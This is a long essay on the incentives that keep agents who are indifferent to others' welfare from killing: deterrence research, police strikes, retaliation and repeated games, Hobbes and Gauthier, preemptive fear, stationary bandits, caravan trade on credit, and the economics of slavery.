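Becker cited two early studies of seven serious crimes across American states, in which the chance of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity. Nagin has little faith in the research of that period. States that imprison more people may have less crime because the prisoners are locked up, even if the threat of prison deters no one else. Crime also affects punishment. If a crime wave overwhelms the courts, the chance of conviction falls because crime has risen, but a simple comparison will make it look as if the lower chance of conviction caused the crime.

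Studies from the 1990s onwards followed states over time, but they compared crime with the number of prisoners per head. That number rises both when courts convict more people and when they give longer sentences, so we can't use it to work out which of the two deters crime.

Nagin finds five later studies convincing. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines, and found that an imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The two groups were alike in age, race and time served, but the people with two strikes had about 20% fewer arrests.

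The other three studies found no clear evidence of deterrence. Raphael and Ludwig examined Project Exile, which prosecuted gun offenders with criminal records in Richmond, Virginia, in federal courts, where sentences were much longer. They compared adult with juvenile arrests for homicide, and gun homicides in Richmond with those in cities that had followed a similar trend. The tougher sentences made no apparent difference. Lee and McCrary used individual criminal histories in Florida to look for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when offenders start being tried in adult courts. The drop they found was tiny and not statistically significant. Hjalmarsson used a national survey in which young men's estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults. She found no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

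Nagin concludes that a short stay in prison deters much more than the same time added to an already long sentence. His 2013 review for economists, also called *Deterrence*, finds that lengthening long sentences has a modest effect at most. He also narrows the old claim about certainty. He thinks the chance of being *caught* deters people, rather than the chance of being punished once caught. The studies of 18-year-olds fit this narrower claim better. Punishment becomes both more likely and more severe at 18, but the chance of arrest need not change. If more certain punishment were enough to deter people, offending should have fallen at that age.

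The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's work, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. But being caught deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant, as it did for the people who owed fines. The effects also vary widely between threats. An older version of the summary quotes Nagin as saying that they range from none to seemingly very large.

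Most of this research is also only indirectly relevant to murder. Some of it concerns people who don't pay fines, and of the five studies only the one on Project Exile measured homicide directly. The National Institute of Justice quotes the National Academy of Sciences as finding that research on the death penalty is uninformative about whether executions increase, decrease or have no effect on homicide rates.

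These studies also leave it unclear how much peace depends on punishment, because they measure what happens when a penalty changes from one level to another. As Nagin observes, nobody would recommend cutting the sentence for a serious crime to zero, so researchers have little reason to estimate the effect of having any penalty at all. That effect could be enormous even if lengthening an already long sentence adds nothing. For example, a man who would kill his business partner if the law allowed it might be deterred as much by 20 years in prison as by 30.

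### The actual and the perceived chance

Becker's p is the share of offences that end in a conviction. The closest police figure is the clearance rate, roughly the share of recorded crimes for which police have arrested and charged a suspect. American police have cleared somewhat more than half of homicides in recent years. Some of those suspects are not convicted, so the chance of conviction is lower.

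If the chance of being caught is only 1 in 4 and punishment is as bad as losing $1 million, the killer in the alley faces an expected loss of $250,000, which is 5,000 times the $50 he hopes to find. An agent that gives no weight to others' welfare would not take that bet unless it were very fond of risk. For the heir with $5 million to gain and $20 million to lose, the expected loss at 1 in 4 only equals the gain. A fairly ordinary clearance rate can therefore be enough to protect strangers from being killed for their wallets while giving rich relatives rather little protection from their heirs.

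An average like this is a poor guide to any one person's risk of being caught. It combines killings in quarrels at home, where the police know whom to look for, with killings in the street, where they may have no idea. It also covers only murders that were committed and that the police recognised, so it leaves out a poisoning that a doctor mistook for heart failure. If many would-be killers held back because they were certain to be caught, the chance they faced could have been much higher than the clearance rate suggests.

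Deterrence depends on how likely people *believe* they are to be caught. Tyler (2024) concludes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules. In the literature he reviews, the likelihood of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. But people can be badly wrong about the likelihood, and *Toward a Theory of Police Effects* describes a dispute over how closely the perceived risk follows the actual one. Nagin and his colleagues argue that more police, deployed in the right places, raise the actual chance of arrest and therefore the chance that would-be offenders perceive. Pickett and Roche reply that perceived risk often bears little resemblance to actual risk, in which case extra officers might not deter anyone.

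People who have had little to do with the courts tend to overestimate the risk of being caught, and experienced offenders learn that it is smaller than they thought. An agent that gives no weight to others' welfare might therefore do no harm for years because it overestimates this risk, and become more dangerous after getting away with something minor.

### Three places that lost their police

If a city hires a few more officers, people may not change their beliefs about the chance of arrest. When the police disappear altogether, everybody hears about it, and the chance of arrest falls far more than any government would arrange on purpose.

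In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of the Danish police force and deported many of its members to concentration camps. The country had no regular police until the liberation the following May. Robbery and theft rose steeply, while fraud and embezzlement appear to have changed much less. This is what we would expect if fear of arrest had been holding thieves back. An embezzler's victim usually knows who did it, so embezzlers risked exposure even without detectives. But goods were also scarce in that last winter of the occupation, stolen property was easy to sell, and crime had been rising before the arrests. The records are also hard to compare with those of earlier years because there were no police to take reports.

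The Montreal police walked out on 7 October 1969 and were back at work within a day. Robbers raided banks, crowds smashed windows and looted shops, and a gunman killed a provincial policeman. Some of the violence came from a separate dispute, in which taxi drivers angry about a limousine company's hold on airport traffic attacked its garage. The policeman was shot there. The firefighters had stopped work too. We also can't learn much about murder from a single day, because murder is so rare that one or two deaths can look like a trend.

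Murder was more prominent in the third case. In February 2017 the military police of Espírito Santo, a Brazilian state, stopped patrolling while their relatives blocked the gates of the barracks. People looted shops, and within days killings had risen far above their usual level. The federal government sent soldiers, so armed patrols were absent for only part of the stoppage. Gangs may have used the opportunity to take revenge on rivals, and some of those killings might have happened later in the year if the police had stayed at work. In that case, counting killings only until the police returned would exaggerate how many deaths their absence caused.

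Suppose that the chance of punishment falls from p₀ to p₁ and nothing else changes. Under the rule for when an agent does harm, the people who start offending are those for whom

p₁S < G − R − V − wH < p₀S

Some people may offend during a police strike because the old expected sanction was enough to stop them and the new one isn't. If crime rises and we can rule out other causes, it's fair to say that the police had been restraining some people, though not necessarily through the threat of punishment. As Nagin notes, police can deter people by their mere presence, and they also break up fights before anybody dies. The number of people involved may also be small. If a strike in a city of a million led to 100 extra murders by 100 different killers, we would learn something about one inhabitant in 10,000.

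The rise also doesn't show that the new offenders gave their victims zero weight. Suppose a man would gain $100,000 by killing someone to whom he owes money, that punishment would be as bad for him as losing $1 million, and that a strike cuts his chance of punishment from 1 in 4 to 1 in 100. The expected sanction falls from $250,000 to $10,000, so the murder is now worth $90,000 to him before he considers the victim. If we value the victim's loss at $10 million, as before, he will kill if he gives that loss any weight below 0.009. A man just under that threshold would commit the murder even though he cares about his creditor more than many people care about strangers, and would pay almost $90,000 to save the creditor's life.

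The great majority neither looted nor killed, but the inequality doesn't show that they cared about other people. They may have stayed below p₁S because they gave others some weight, or because they had little to gain, had too much to lose from retaliation, or had something better to do. A rule against harming, or habit, would also have kept them peaceful.

Criminals still risked punishment during the strikes, because most people in Montreal could expect the police to return, and detectives can investigate a murder months after it happens. Even a 1 in 100 chance of punishment would be more than enough to stop the killer in the alley. But if a stolen television is worth $500 to a looter and punishment would be as bad as losing $5,000, a fall in the chance of punishment from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50 cuts his expected sanction from $1,000 to $100, and he takes the television. So even in a city where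 nobody gave any weight to others' welfare, we should expect a police strike to bring a lot of looting and very few murders for spare change.

Glaucon might have predicted much worse, but he was describing a man whose ring made him invisible. In these places, neighbours could still recognise looters, and a shopkeeper could still shoot them.

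## Retaliation, reputation and fear of being attacked first

A shopkeeper with a gun can deter a looter even if the police never come back. The risk of being shot is part of R, the expected loss from retaliation in the rule for when an agent does harm.

### The victim's own defence

When two strangers meet once and nobody else is around, only the victim can hurt the attacker. The risk of being hurt can deter the attacker even if neither stranger cares about the other. A victim who gives the attacker's welfare no weight still wants to live, so fighting back is his best move as long as it might save him.

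Suppose the defence succeeds with probability q, and the attacker then gains nothing and loses D. The attack is worth (1 − q)G − qD, so an indifferent attacker with nothing better to do goes ahead only if

q < G / (G + D)

With the stakes of the dark alley, the limit is again about 1 in 20,000, and almost every adult poses a greater risk than that. For the heir, who has $5 million to gain and $20 million to lose, the limit is 1 in 5, and the risk from a rich uncle asleep in bed may well be lower.

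Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that differences in strength matter less than people suppose, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by secret plotting or by joining with others. If so, no attacker can ignore the risk of retaliation, but nobody can rely on his own strength for safety.

Weapons can deter fighting by making it more harmful. *The Costs of Conflict* compares two models and finds cooperation more likely in the one where heavier arms make fighting more destructive. But a gun under the counter protects a shopkeeper only if he reaches it in time, and a looter who knows about it has a reason to shoot first.

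### When the same two people keep meeting

A victim who survives can retaliate later. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose that neither player gives the other's welfare any weight, and that both cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Let δ be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), because the defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

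δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) gives the general formula for the minimum δ, which is the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs from exploiting and from mutual defection. If the payoff from exploiting were 21 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.9.

The threat to retaliate is believable even though neither player is angry, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. But if both players defect from the start, each is also doing the best he can given what the other does, so repetition makes peace between indifferent players possible but doesn't guarantee it.

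The discount factor also has to cover the chance of meeting again. If a trader values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's, and has only an even chance of seeing his partner next year, δ is 0.45 and he cheats. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides know which round is the last. If they know they will meet exactly ten times, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth round, so both do. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. People often cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. The political scientist Tingley notes that experiments tend to find more cooperation when people are more likely to meet again.

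That finding can reverse when one fight would settle who is stronger from then on. Suppose two rivals share land that yields 8 a year. In peace, each gets 4 and spends 1 on guards, which leaves 3. If they fight, they lose this year's harvest, and each has an even chance of holding all the land afterwards without needing guards. Fighting is worth 4δ/(1 − δ) on average and peace is worth 3/(1 − δ), so an indifferent rival fights if δ is above 0.75. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, analyse a setting like this, where the rivals can't make binding agreements about arms. They predicted that conflict would become more likely as the future mattered more, and subjects in their laboratory experiment behaved that way.

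### Who retaliates for the dead

A victim who has been killed cannot retaliate. The killer keeps what he gained, though he may regret losing a profitable partner. Any revenge must come from the victim's kin or allies, or from bystanders, and they have to learn who did it, find it worth responding, and be strong enough to hurt him.

The easiest way to retaliate against a killer is to refuse to deal with him. Suppose a man plays the same prisoner's dilemma with ten neighbours every month, with a discount factor of 0.9. If all ten stop cooperating with him from next month, he loses 2 a month from each, which is worth 180 to him today. If they have an even chance of finding out that he killed someone, his expected loss is 90, and he won't kill for a gain smaller than that. If wearing a mask lowers the chance to 1 in 100, his expected loss is only 1.8. He loses nothing if he is leaving town for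 good this month, or if he is strong enough to take what he wants from his neighbours whether they cooperate or not.

Indifferent neighbours may not bother to punish a killer, since they don't mourn the victim and cooperating with him still yields 3 a month. They might stop cooperating if they take the murder as a sign of how he will treat them. They and the killer might also defect because each expects the other to, which would make both expectations correct. But if everyone expects cooperation to continue, that outcome is just as stable. R therefore depends a good deal on local custom among indifferent people.

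Indifferent relatives would be less willing to take revenge by force, since it is dangerous and does nothing for the dead. An indifferent brother would take the risk only if it made him safer, for instance by showing that people who attack his family suffer for it. But most killers don't live among indifferent people. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) describes an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which strangers played only once and paid a unit for every unit they took from someone else. Punishing could neither improve anyone's later behaviour nor narrow the gap in payoffs, but 60% of those who had cooperated still punished defectors. According to the book *Virtuous Violence*, people who kill in retaliation often think the victim deserves to die, whatever the law says. An indifferent agent that ignored such feelings because it had none would badly underestimate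 R.

Allies also have to agree to act. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an alliance of states that votes on whether to retaliate. An attacker gains B if the alliance does nothing and loses C if it retaliates, so the attacker holds back if the chance of retaliation is at least B/(B + C). This threshold has the same form as the limit for self-defence.

The voting rule greatly affects the chance of revenge. Suppose a murdered man has four brothers, each with a 60% chance of wanting revenge, independently of the others. If any one of them can start a feud, the chance of revenge is 97%. If all four have to agree, it is 13%, below the 1 in 5 needed to deter the heir above. But if each brother has a 10% chance of mistaking an accident for murder, letting any one of them act gives a 34% chance of attacking an innocent man after an accident. Aambø concedes that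 real allies share information and influence each other, so their errors wouldn't be independent.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a character called the Foole, who believes there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that everyone is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, so he sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes considers cases where the other party has already done their share, or where some power can enforce the agreement.

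His first reply is that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee. A man who does something likely to destroy him has not acted wisely just because an accident saves him. His second reply is that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who openly says it is reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in a group only if its members misjudge him, and he can't reasonably count on that.

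Hobbes's reply doesn't require the Foole to care about anybody. If losing his confederates would be as bad for him as losing $10 million, a gain of $1,000 isn't worth even a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposure. The weak point is Hobbes's confidence that the Foole can't count on other people's mistakes. A Foole who keeps his opinions to himself and betrays people only when the odds are very good may be right to expect that nobody will find out. Hume's sensible knave makes the same bet. Hobbes also considers someone who could seize a kingdom by rebellion, and answers that the rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed and that success would teach others to do the same to him.

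The reply also applies only to harming people whose trust the Foole needs. A raider who kills strangers from across the river breaks no agreement with his own side. If his side shares the loot and admires his courage, the killing may improve his reputation, which would make part of R negative.

### Dispositions that others can read

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to strengthen Hobbes's answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked what sort of person it is in one's interest to be, rather than whether to keep each agreement. A "straightforward maximiser" defects whenever he would gain by it. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, even when he could gain more by cheating them. If others can partly tell which sort a person is, the constrained maximiser gets offers of cooperation that the straightforward maximiser does not.

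We can check this with the payoffs used above, assuming that people meet only once. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q now the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for his own kind and gets exploited. When recognition fails in any other way, both defect. Being a constrained maximiser then pays better if

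p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r)

p must be more than 2.5 times q if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than 6.5 times q if only a tenth are. So the disposition benefits those who have it if people are good judges of character and enough others already share it.

The obvious objection is that an agent who only looked like a constrained maximiser, and cheated whenever it was safe, would do better than either type. If the disguise were perfect, q would be as large as p, and the condition would fail for every r, because its right-hand side is never below 2.

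The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that honest people have feelings such as guilt and sympathy, which show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. In an experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, students who talked for half an hour before playing a single prisoner's dilemma predicted each other's choices better than chance. Frank still expected some impostors to remain, because when nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheaters do well again.

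Even if Frank is right, his argument doesn't show that an indifferent agent is safe. People who feel sympathy give others' welfare some weight, so his argument explains why indifferent people might be rare. Gauthier's agent can give others' welfare no weight and still refrain from cheating, because he follows a rule about how to treat cooperators. As Gauthier accepts, the rule gives little protection to people who are too weak to be worth cooperating with.

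### Striking first out of fear

The prospect of violence from others can give indifferent agents a reason to attack, as well as a reason to hold back. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar left. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and may fear it more because he knows the other has the same fear.

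Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned Schelling's argument into a model of two states deciding whether to buy new weapons. They suggest it can also be read as a model of starting a war. Here is a version with two armed neighbours. Each loses 4 by attacking, gains 1 by catching the other off guard, and loses 10 by holding back when attacked. The table gives one neighbour's payoffs.

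| | The other attacks | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −4 | −3 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Both neighbours would most like to be left alone. If each is sure that the other will hold back, neither attacks. But if one thinks there is a chance x that the other will attack, attacking is worth −3 − x to him and holding back is worth −10x, so he attacks if x is above a third. He gives the other man's welfare no weight, but all he gains from the attack is safety.

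A person may strike first even if he cares a great deal about the other, though caring raises the chance of attack he will tolerate before doing so. If he gives the other's payoff a weight of ½, he attacks when x is above 59%. If he weighs both payoffs equally, he still attacks above 72%, because a fight between two prepared men does them less total harm than an ambush of one by the other.

Baliga and Sjöström explain how people could come to believe the chance was as high as a third. They suppose that the cost of attacking differs from person to person and that nobody knows anyone else's. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, people whose cost is below 1, about 13% of the population, attack whatever they expect. Knowing this, anyone with a cost below about 2.1 attacks too, which brings the share to 27%. Fear of this larger group raises the share to 42%, then 60%, then 80%, and at the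 next step everyone attacks. In their model, this can happen even when aggressive people are extremely rare.

The fear spreads to everybody if what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition holds. For every cost c, the share of people with a cost below c must be at least c/d, where d is the loss from holding back under attack (10 in the table). If too few people have low costs, the spread stops early. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) also show what happens when some people would rather suffer an attack than make one. If costs ran evenly from 0 to 20, half the population would have that preference. About 9% of people would then attack, compared with the 5% who would do so in any case. A community where many people find violence repugnant is therefore safer for everyone, including anyone indifferent to others' welfare.

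Talking can help prevent conflict, even though everyone has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the most aggressive and the most peaceful types both send a friendly message, while those in between admit to being tough because they most want to know what the other side will do. If both sides admit to being tough, neither attacks. If both send friendly messages, most people hold back, because the types most likely to attack out of fear would have admitted to being tough. Talking brings the chance of conflict close to zero only if the most aggressive types are very rare. It doesn't work if striking first brings a large advantage, as a first shot that kills often does, because people then want to attack even when they expect peace.

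O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010) apply similar reasoning to American murders in *Homicide in black and white*. They note that Black Americans are about six times as likely as white Americans to die by homicide, and argue that individual characteristics can't account for the gap. They think any good explanation has to allow that people sometimes kill to avoid being killed, so that disputes escalate where everyone expects danger. In *Peaceable kingdoms and war zones* (2007), they try to explain why Newark's murder rate doubled between 2000 and 2006 while the national rate hardly changed. Gunfire increased much less than the likelihood that a shooting would kill, as one would expect if frightened people had started shooting to kill. This pattern fits their model, though it can't show what any particular gunman was afraid of.

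### How caring can weaken deterrence

If peace depends on people being ready to strike back, a kinder population might be less peaceful. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, pointed out that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal. But altruists are also less tempted to betray others, so the overall effect on peace could go either way.

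Alger and Weibull work out both effects for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gives the other's payoff weight w. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 whatever w is, because the victim gets 0, while mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3w. Once w reaches ⅔, neither player gains by exploiting the other, so no threat is necessary. Below ⅔, cooperation depends on the threat of permanent retaliation. Defecting against a defector is worth 1 + w, while cooperating with him is worth 5w. If w is above ¼, the threat isn't credible, because a player would rather give in than retaliate.

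| Weight each gives the other | Discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 0.5 |
| 0.1 | at least 0.44 |
| 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| between 0.25 and 0.67 | none |
| 0.67 or more | any |

A little or a lot of concern for the other player therefore helps cooperation, but a moderate amount ruins it. The range of weights that ruins cooperation depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the range disappears, because a weight of ¼ is already enough to remove the temptation to defect. Alger and Weibull also assume that both players have the same weight and that the only punishment is to defect forever. If the weights differ, a player with a weight of zero can defect in every round against a player with a weight of 0.3. The second player will keep cooperating, because cooperating is worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to them and defecting is worth only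 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

Hwang and Bowles obtain a similar result in a one-time game where people contribute to a common project and can then pay to punish each other. Each player gives the others' welfare a baseline weight, but raises it for those who contribute more than half of what they could and lowers it for those who contribute less. Players punish anyone whose weight falls below zero. Suppose that contributing nothing lowers the weight by 0.2, and that a contributor gets back a fifth of each unit he puts in. With a baseline of zero, people contribute half of what they could, the least that avoids punishment. With a baseline of 0.1, that minimum falls to a quarter, and so do contributions. Contributions start to rise again only when the baseline passes 0.12.

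This result depends on people who enjoy hurting shirkers, and so give shirkers' welfare a negative weight. Agents who stayed indifferent to everyone would never pay to punish in this game. Some evidence suggests that real altruists are lenient. In a study that Hwang and Bowles cite, American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. But Hwang and Bowles note that caring about a shirker's victims could make people angrier with him, which might cancel the effect. That seems quite likely for a murder, because the victim loses so much more.

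*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) comes closer to modelling third-party retaliation for a killing, because it doesn't rely on the victim to retaliate. In its model, islanders drink beer in adjoining gardens. They finish one by one, and each either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it does the neighbour 1 unit of harm and saves the thrower effort worth between 0 and 1, depending on how far away the bin is. If there were only one bottle, an islander would throw it whenever the saving exceeded the weight he gives to others' welfare, so more altruism would always be better.

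If the series of bottles never ends, everyone who finishes one later can throw it into the offender's garden. Indifferent islanders prefer to do this because it saves them a walk. An indifferent offender therefore expects to lose 1 in every later period, a loss with a present value of δ/(1 − δ), while throwing a bottle saves at most 1. If δ is at least 0.5, the loss is at least as large as the saving, so nobody throws the first bottle.

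Now suppose that everyone gives others a weight of 0.9, that δ is 0.6, and that savings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The islanders rarely want to litter, but they are also unwilling to punish, and an offender hardly minds if bottles land in his garden instead of someone else's. The harshest punishment they can sustain is a loss of only about 0.03 to him. That loss and his concern for his neighbour deter him from littering if he would save less than about 0.93, but not if he would save 0.95. Povey proves that, however patient the islanders are, they can't keep the island free of litter if the weight is close enough to 1.

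Povey assumes that everyone has the same weight, lives forever, and sees every throw and how much the thrower saved. The islanders also profit from punishing, which is a large part of why indifference works so well for them. If punishing a murderer required a dangerous chase through the woods, an indifferent islander would join only if he expected the others to punish him for staying home.

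## Trade, extortion and forced labour as alternatives to killing

An indifferent agent may spare someone whose death nobody would punish or avenge, because that person is more useful to it alive. The LessWrong commenter made this point about psychopaths. It concerns V, the value of the agent's best alternative.

The dark-alley commenter accepted much of this but took less comfort from it. The commenter wrote that a psychopath you deal with will probably hurt you rather than kill you, because other kinds of harm bring more profit for less risk. A psychopath might cheat you out of some money and use you to meet your friends, but would only occasionally gain from killing you, for instance if you stood in the way of a big business deal.

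### Ranking the options by profit and by harm

Imagine an armed man comes across a farmer in a valley with no police and no neighbours. The farmer grows 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 40 to live. He also has 50 sacks in store, 20 of them well hidden. The table gives invented figures for how many sacks each option would bring the armed man over ten years, without discounting.

| What the armed man does | What he gains | What the farmer loses |
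|---|---|---|
| Enslaves the farmer | 400 | 650 and his freedom |
| Taxes him 30 sacks a year | 300 | 300 |
| Trades with him every year | 80 | nothing (he gains 100) |
| Threatens him once and takes the whole store | 50 | 50 |
| Sells him worthless seed | 40 | 40 |
| Kills him and takes what he can find | 30 | his life |
| Leaves him alone | 0 | 0 |

The figure for slavery assumes that a captive grows only 90 sacks a year and eats 40, and that guarding the captive uses up another 15. That leaves 35 sacks a year for the armed man, and he also takes the store.

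If the armed man gives the farmer's welfare no weight, he looks only at the middle column. Killing is the worst option for the farmer and nearly the worst for the armed man, since a dead farmer can't reveal where the other 20 sacks are. The armed man most prefers to enslave the farmer, which is the second worst option for the farmer. Trade, the best option for the farmer, is only the third best for the armed man.

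Slavery brings the armed man 100 sacks more than taxation, but the farmer loses 350 more. The armed man would therefore switch to taxation if he gave the farmer's losses a moderate weight, above about 0.29. If we also count the farmer's loss of freedom, a smaller weight would be enough.

The ranking depends on how long the armed man can stay. If he is passing through and will never return, he can't collect taxes or guard a captive, and his best option is to threaten the farmer and take the store. The farmer survives, though, because he can offer more than the 30 sacks that killing him would bring. *Efficient Plunder* argues more generally that plunderers and victims both have reasons to make plunder less wasteful, and that this limits how destructive even a world full of violent thieves can become.

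Extortion, however, works only if the victim has something to hand over and believes the threat. In Parikh's car sale example, if Sona refuses to give up her car at gunpoint, she loses $1,000 and Ravi gains nothing. Once she has refused, a spiteful Ravi has a reason to hurt her, but an indifferent one does not. If the indifferent Ravi plans to threaten other sellers, though, he may hurt her anyway so that they take him seriously.

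### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to whole populations in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also used his army against roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits soon left and Feng went on taking people's money.

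The difference is that a bandit who stays has an interest in what his victims produce next year. Suppose that if he takes everything he gets 100 this year and 10 in each later year, because people stop producing what he would steal. If he takes a regular tax instead, he gets 40 every year. (These figures are not Olson's.) With a discount factor of δ, taking everything is worth

100 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

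and taxing is worth 40/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good if 40 ≥ 100 − 90δ, or

δ ≥ 60/90 ≈ 0.67

A bandit who values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's will therefore tax. If he also has a 30% chance each year of losing the district to a rival, his discount factor falls to 0.63, and he takes everything. Olson notes that an autocrat with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again, so subjects may sincerely wish their king a long life.

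People must also believe that the bandit will leave them something. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1998) point out that the bandit gains by making clear how much he will take. But no court can hold an autocrat to his promises, and Olson thinks that subjects never find such promises completely credible.

The settled bandit has an incentive to ban murder and maiming, because dead and crippled people pay less tax. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf preying on elk. But ranchers also slaughter cattle, and the bandit values his subjects only for what he can collect from them. On Olson's reasoning, a ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income will spend another dollar on public order only if it raises that income by at least three dollars. To such a ruler, saving a labourer who would produce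 another $30,000 is worth $10,000, and saving a bedridden old man who produces nothing is worth nothing. He might hang a productive farmer who refuses to pay taxes, if that frightens others into paying.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. Olson himself says that autocrats do most of their damage in pursuit of military power, prestige and larger domains. An indifferent ruler can want any of these things, or want to remake society, and killing some of his subjects may then serve his aims better than keeping them alive. Olson's argument gives an indifferent ruler a reason to spare his subjects if he mainly wants revenue and expects to stay in power.

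### Leaving little to steal

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) describes caravans of middlemen that travelled through west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. The caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, took cloth, tobacco, gin and guns inland and brought back ivory, beeswax and rubber. They were stronger than the villages they visited, since the middlemen controlled the supply of firearms and most villages had no defences. A village could refuse to deal with a caravan that had robbed it, but the caravan could come back and rob it again. Villages therefore had to find other ways to make plunder unprofitable.

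In Leeson's model, the villagers first decide how much to produce, and the caravan then stays at home, trades or plunders. Suppose staying at home is worth 30 to the caravan. If the village has a full store, trading is worth 60 and plundering is worth 100, so the caravan plunders. If the villagers keep only what they need to live on, plundering is worth 10 after the cost of the journey, so the caravan stays at home, which leaves the villagers safe but with nobody to trade with.

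The villagers got around this by buying on credit. The caravan handed over its goods first, and the villagers then went out to collect the ivory or rubber they owed. The caravan couldn't steal rubber that nobody had yet collected, and by the time it returned, the villagers had used up the tobacco and gin. In the example, trade on credit is worth 60δ to the caravan because payment comes later, so it is better than staying at home if δ is above 0.5. The villagers have a reason to pay because the caravan will otherwise seize whatever they have.

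Leeson quotes the traveller Paul Pogge, who reported that traders waited months and even years for goods they had paid for in advance. By the end of the century, producers in the interior were supplying exports worth nearly $4 million a year through Angola alone.

Credit also gave the middlemen a reason to keep the villagers alive and well, since debtors had to be able to pay, and to stop other caravans from attacking them. But this protection could be violent. As an example of middlemen punishing those who wronged them, Leeson describes a business dispute in which attackers plundered three caravans and killed many men. When one chief couldn't repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats from him.

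Credit worked badly as protection when the caravans wanted people, who were already there to be seized, unlike goods a village hadn't yet produced. Leeson finds that travellers rarely mentioned these credit agreements in the first half of the century and often did in the second, after Angola had banned the slave trade and ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. This fits his explanation, but if captives had become harder to sell, caravans would have had less reason to attack villages even without credit. He also relies on the accounts of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. The caravans that bought ivory peacefully often used slaves to carry it.

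### Why a useful person may end up in bondage

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, asks when owning people is profitable. He argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two can. If a man can grow 100 sacks a year on free land, a landowner must pay him about 100 to work on the estate, which leaves the landowner with nothing. If the government forbids the man to leave, the landowner can give him the 40 he needs to live on and keep 60.

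As the land fills up with people, this advantage shrinks. Once an extra worker adds only 45 sacks, a landowner can hire a free man for 45. Owning him would save only 5 sacks, which may not cover the cost of stopping him from running away. Domar concludes that in a society without technical progress, population growth eventually frees the slaves, provided they stay poor.

Domar was thinking of Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. In between, many had left for newly conquered land, and the state needed landowners who could live off their estates while they fought its wars. As late as the early nineteenth century, Russian writers described a landowner's social position by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned how much land he had.

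An indifferent owner also will not free a slave just because free people work better. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and costs 80 in wages, while a slave produces 70 and costs 40 to keep. Freeing the slave would add 30 to output, but the owner would pay 40 more, so he keeps the slave.

Domar admits that England after the Black Death is the weak point in his account. The plague made workers scarce, but serfdom didn't come back. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, other historians have argued that scarcity weakened serfdom, because peasants could move to vacant holdings elsewhere.

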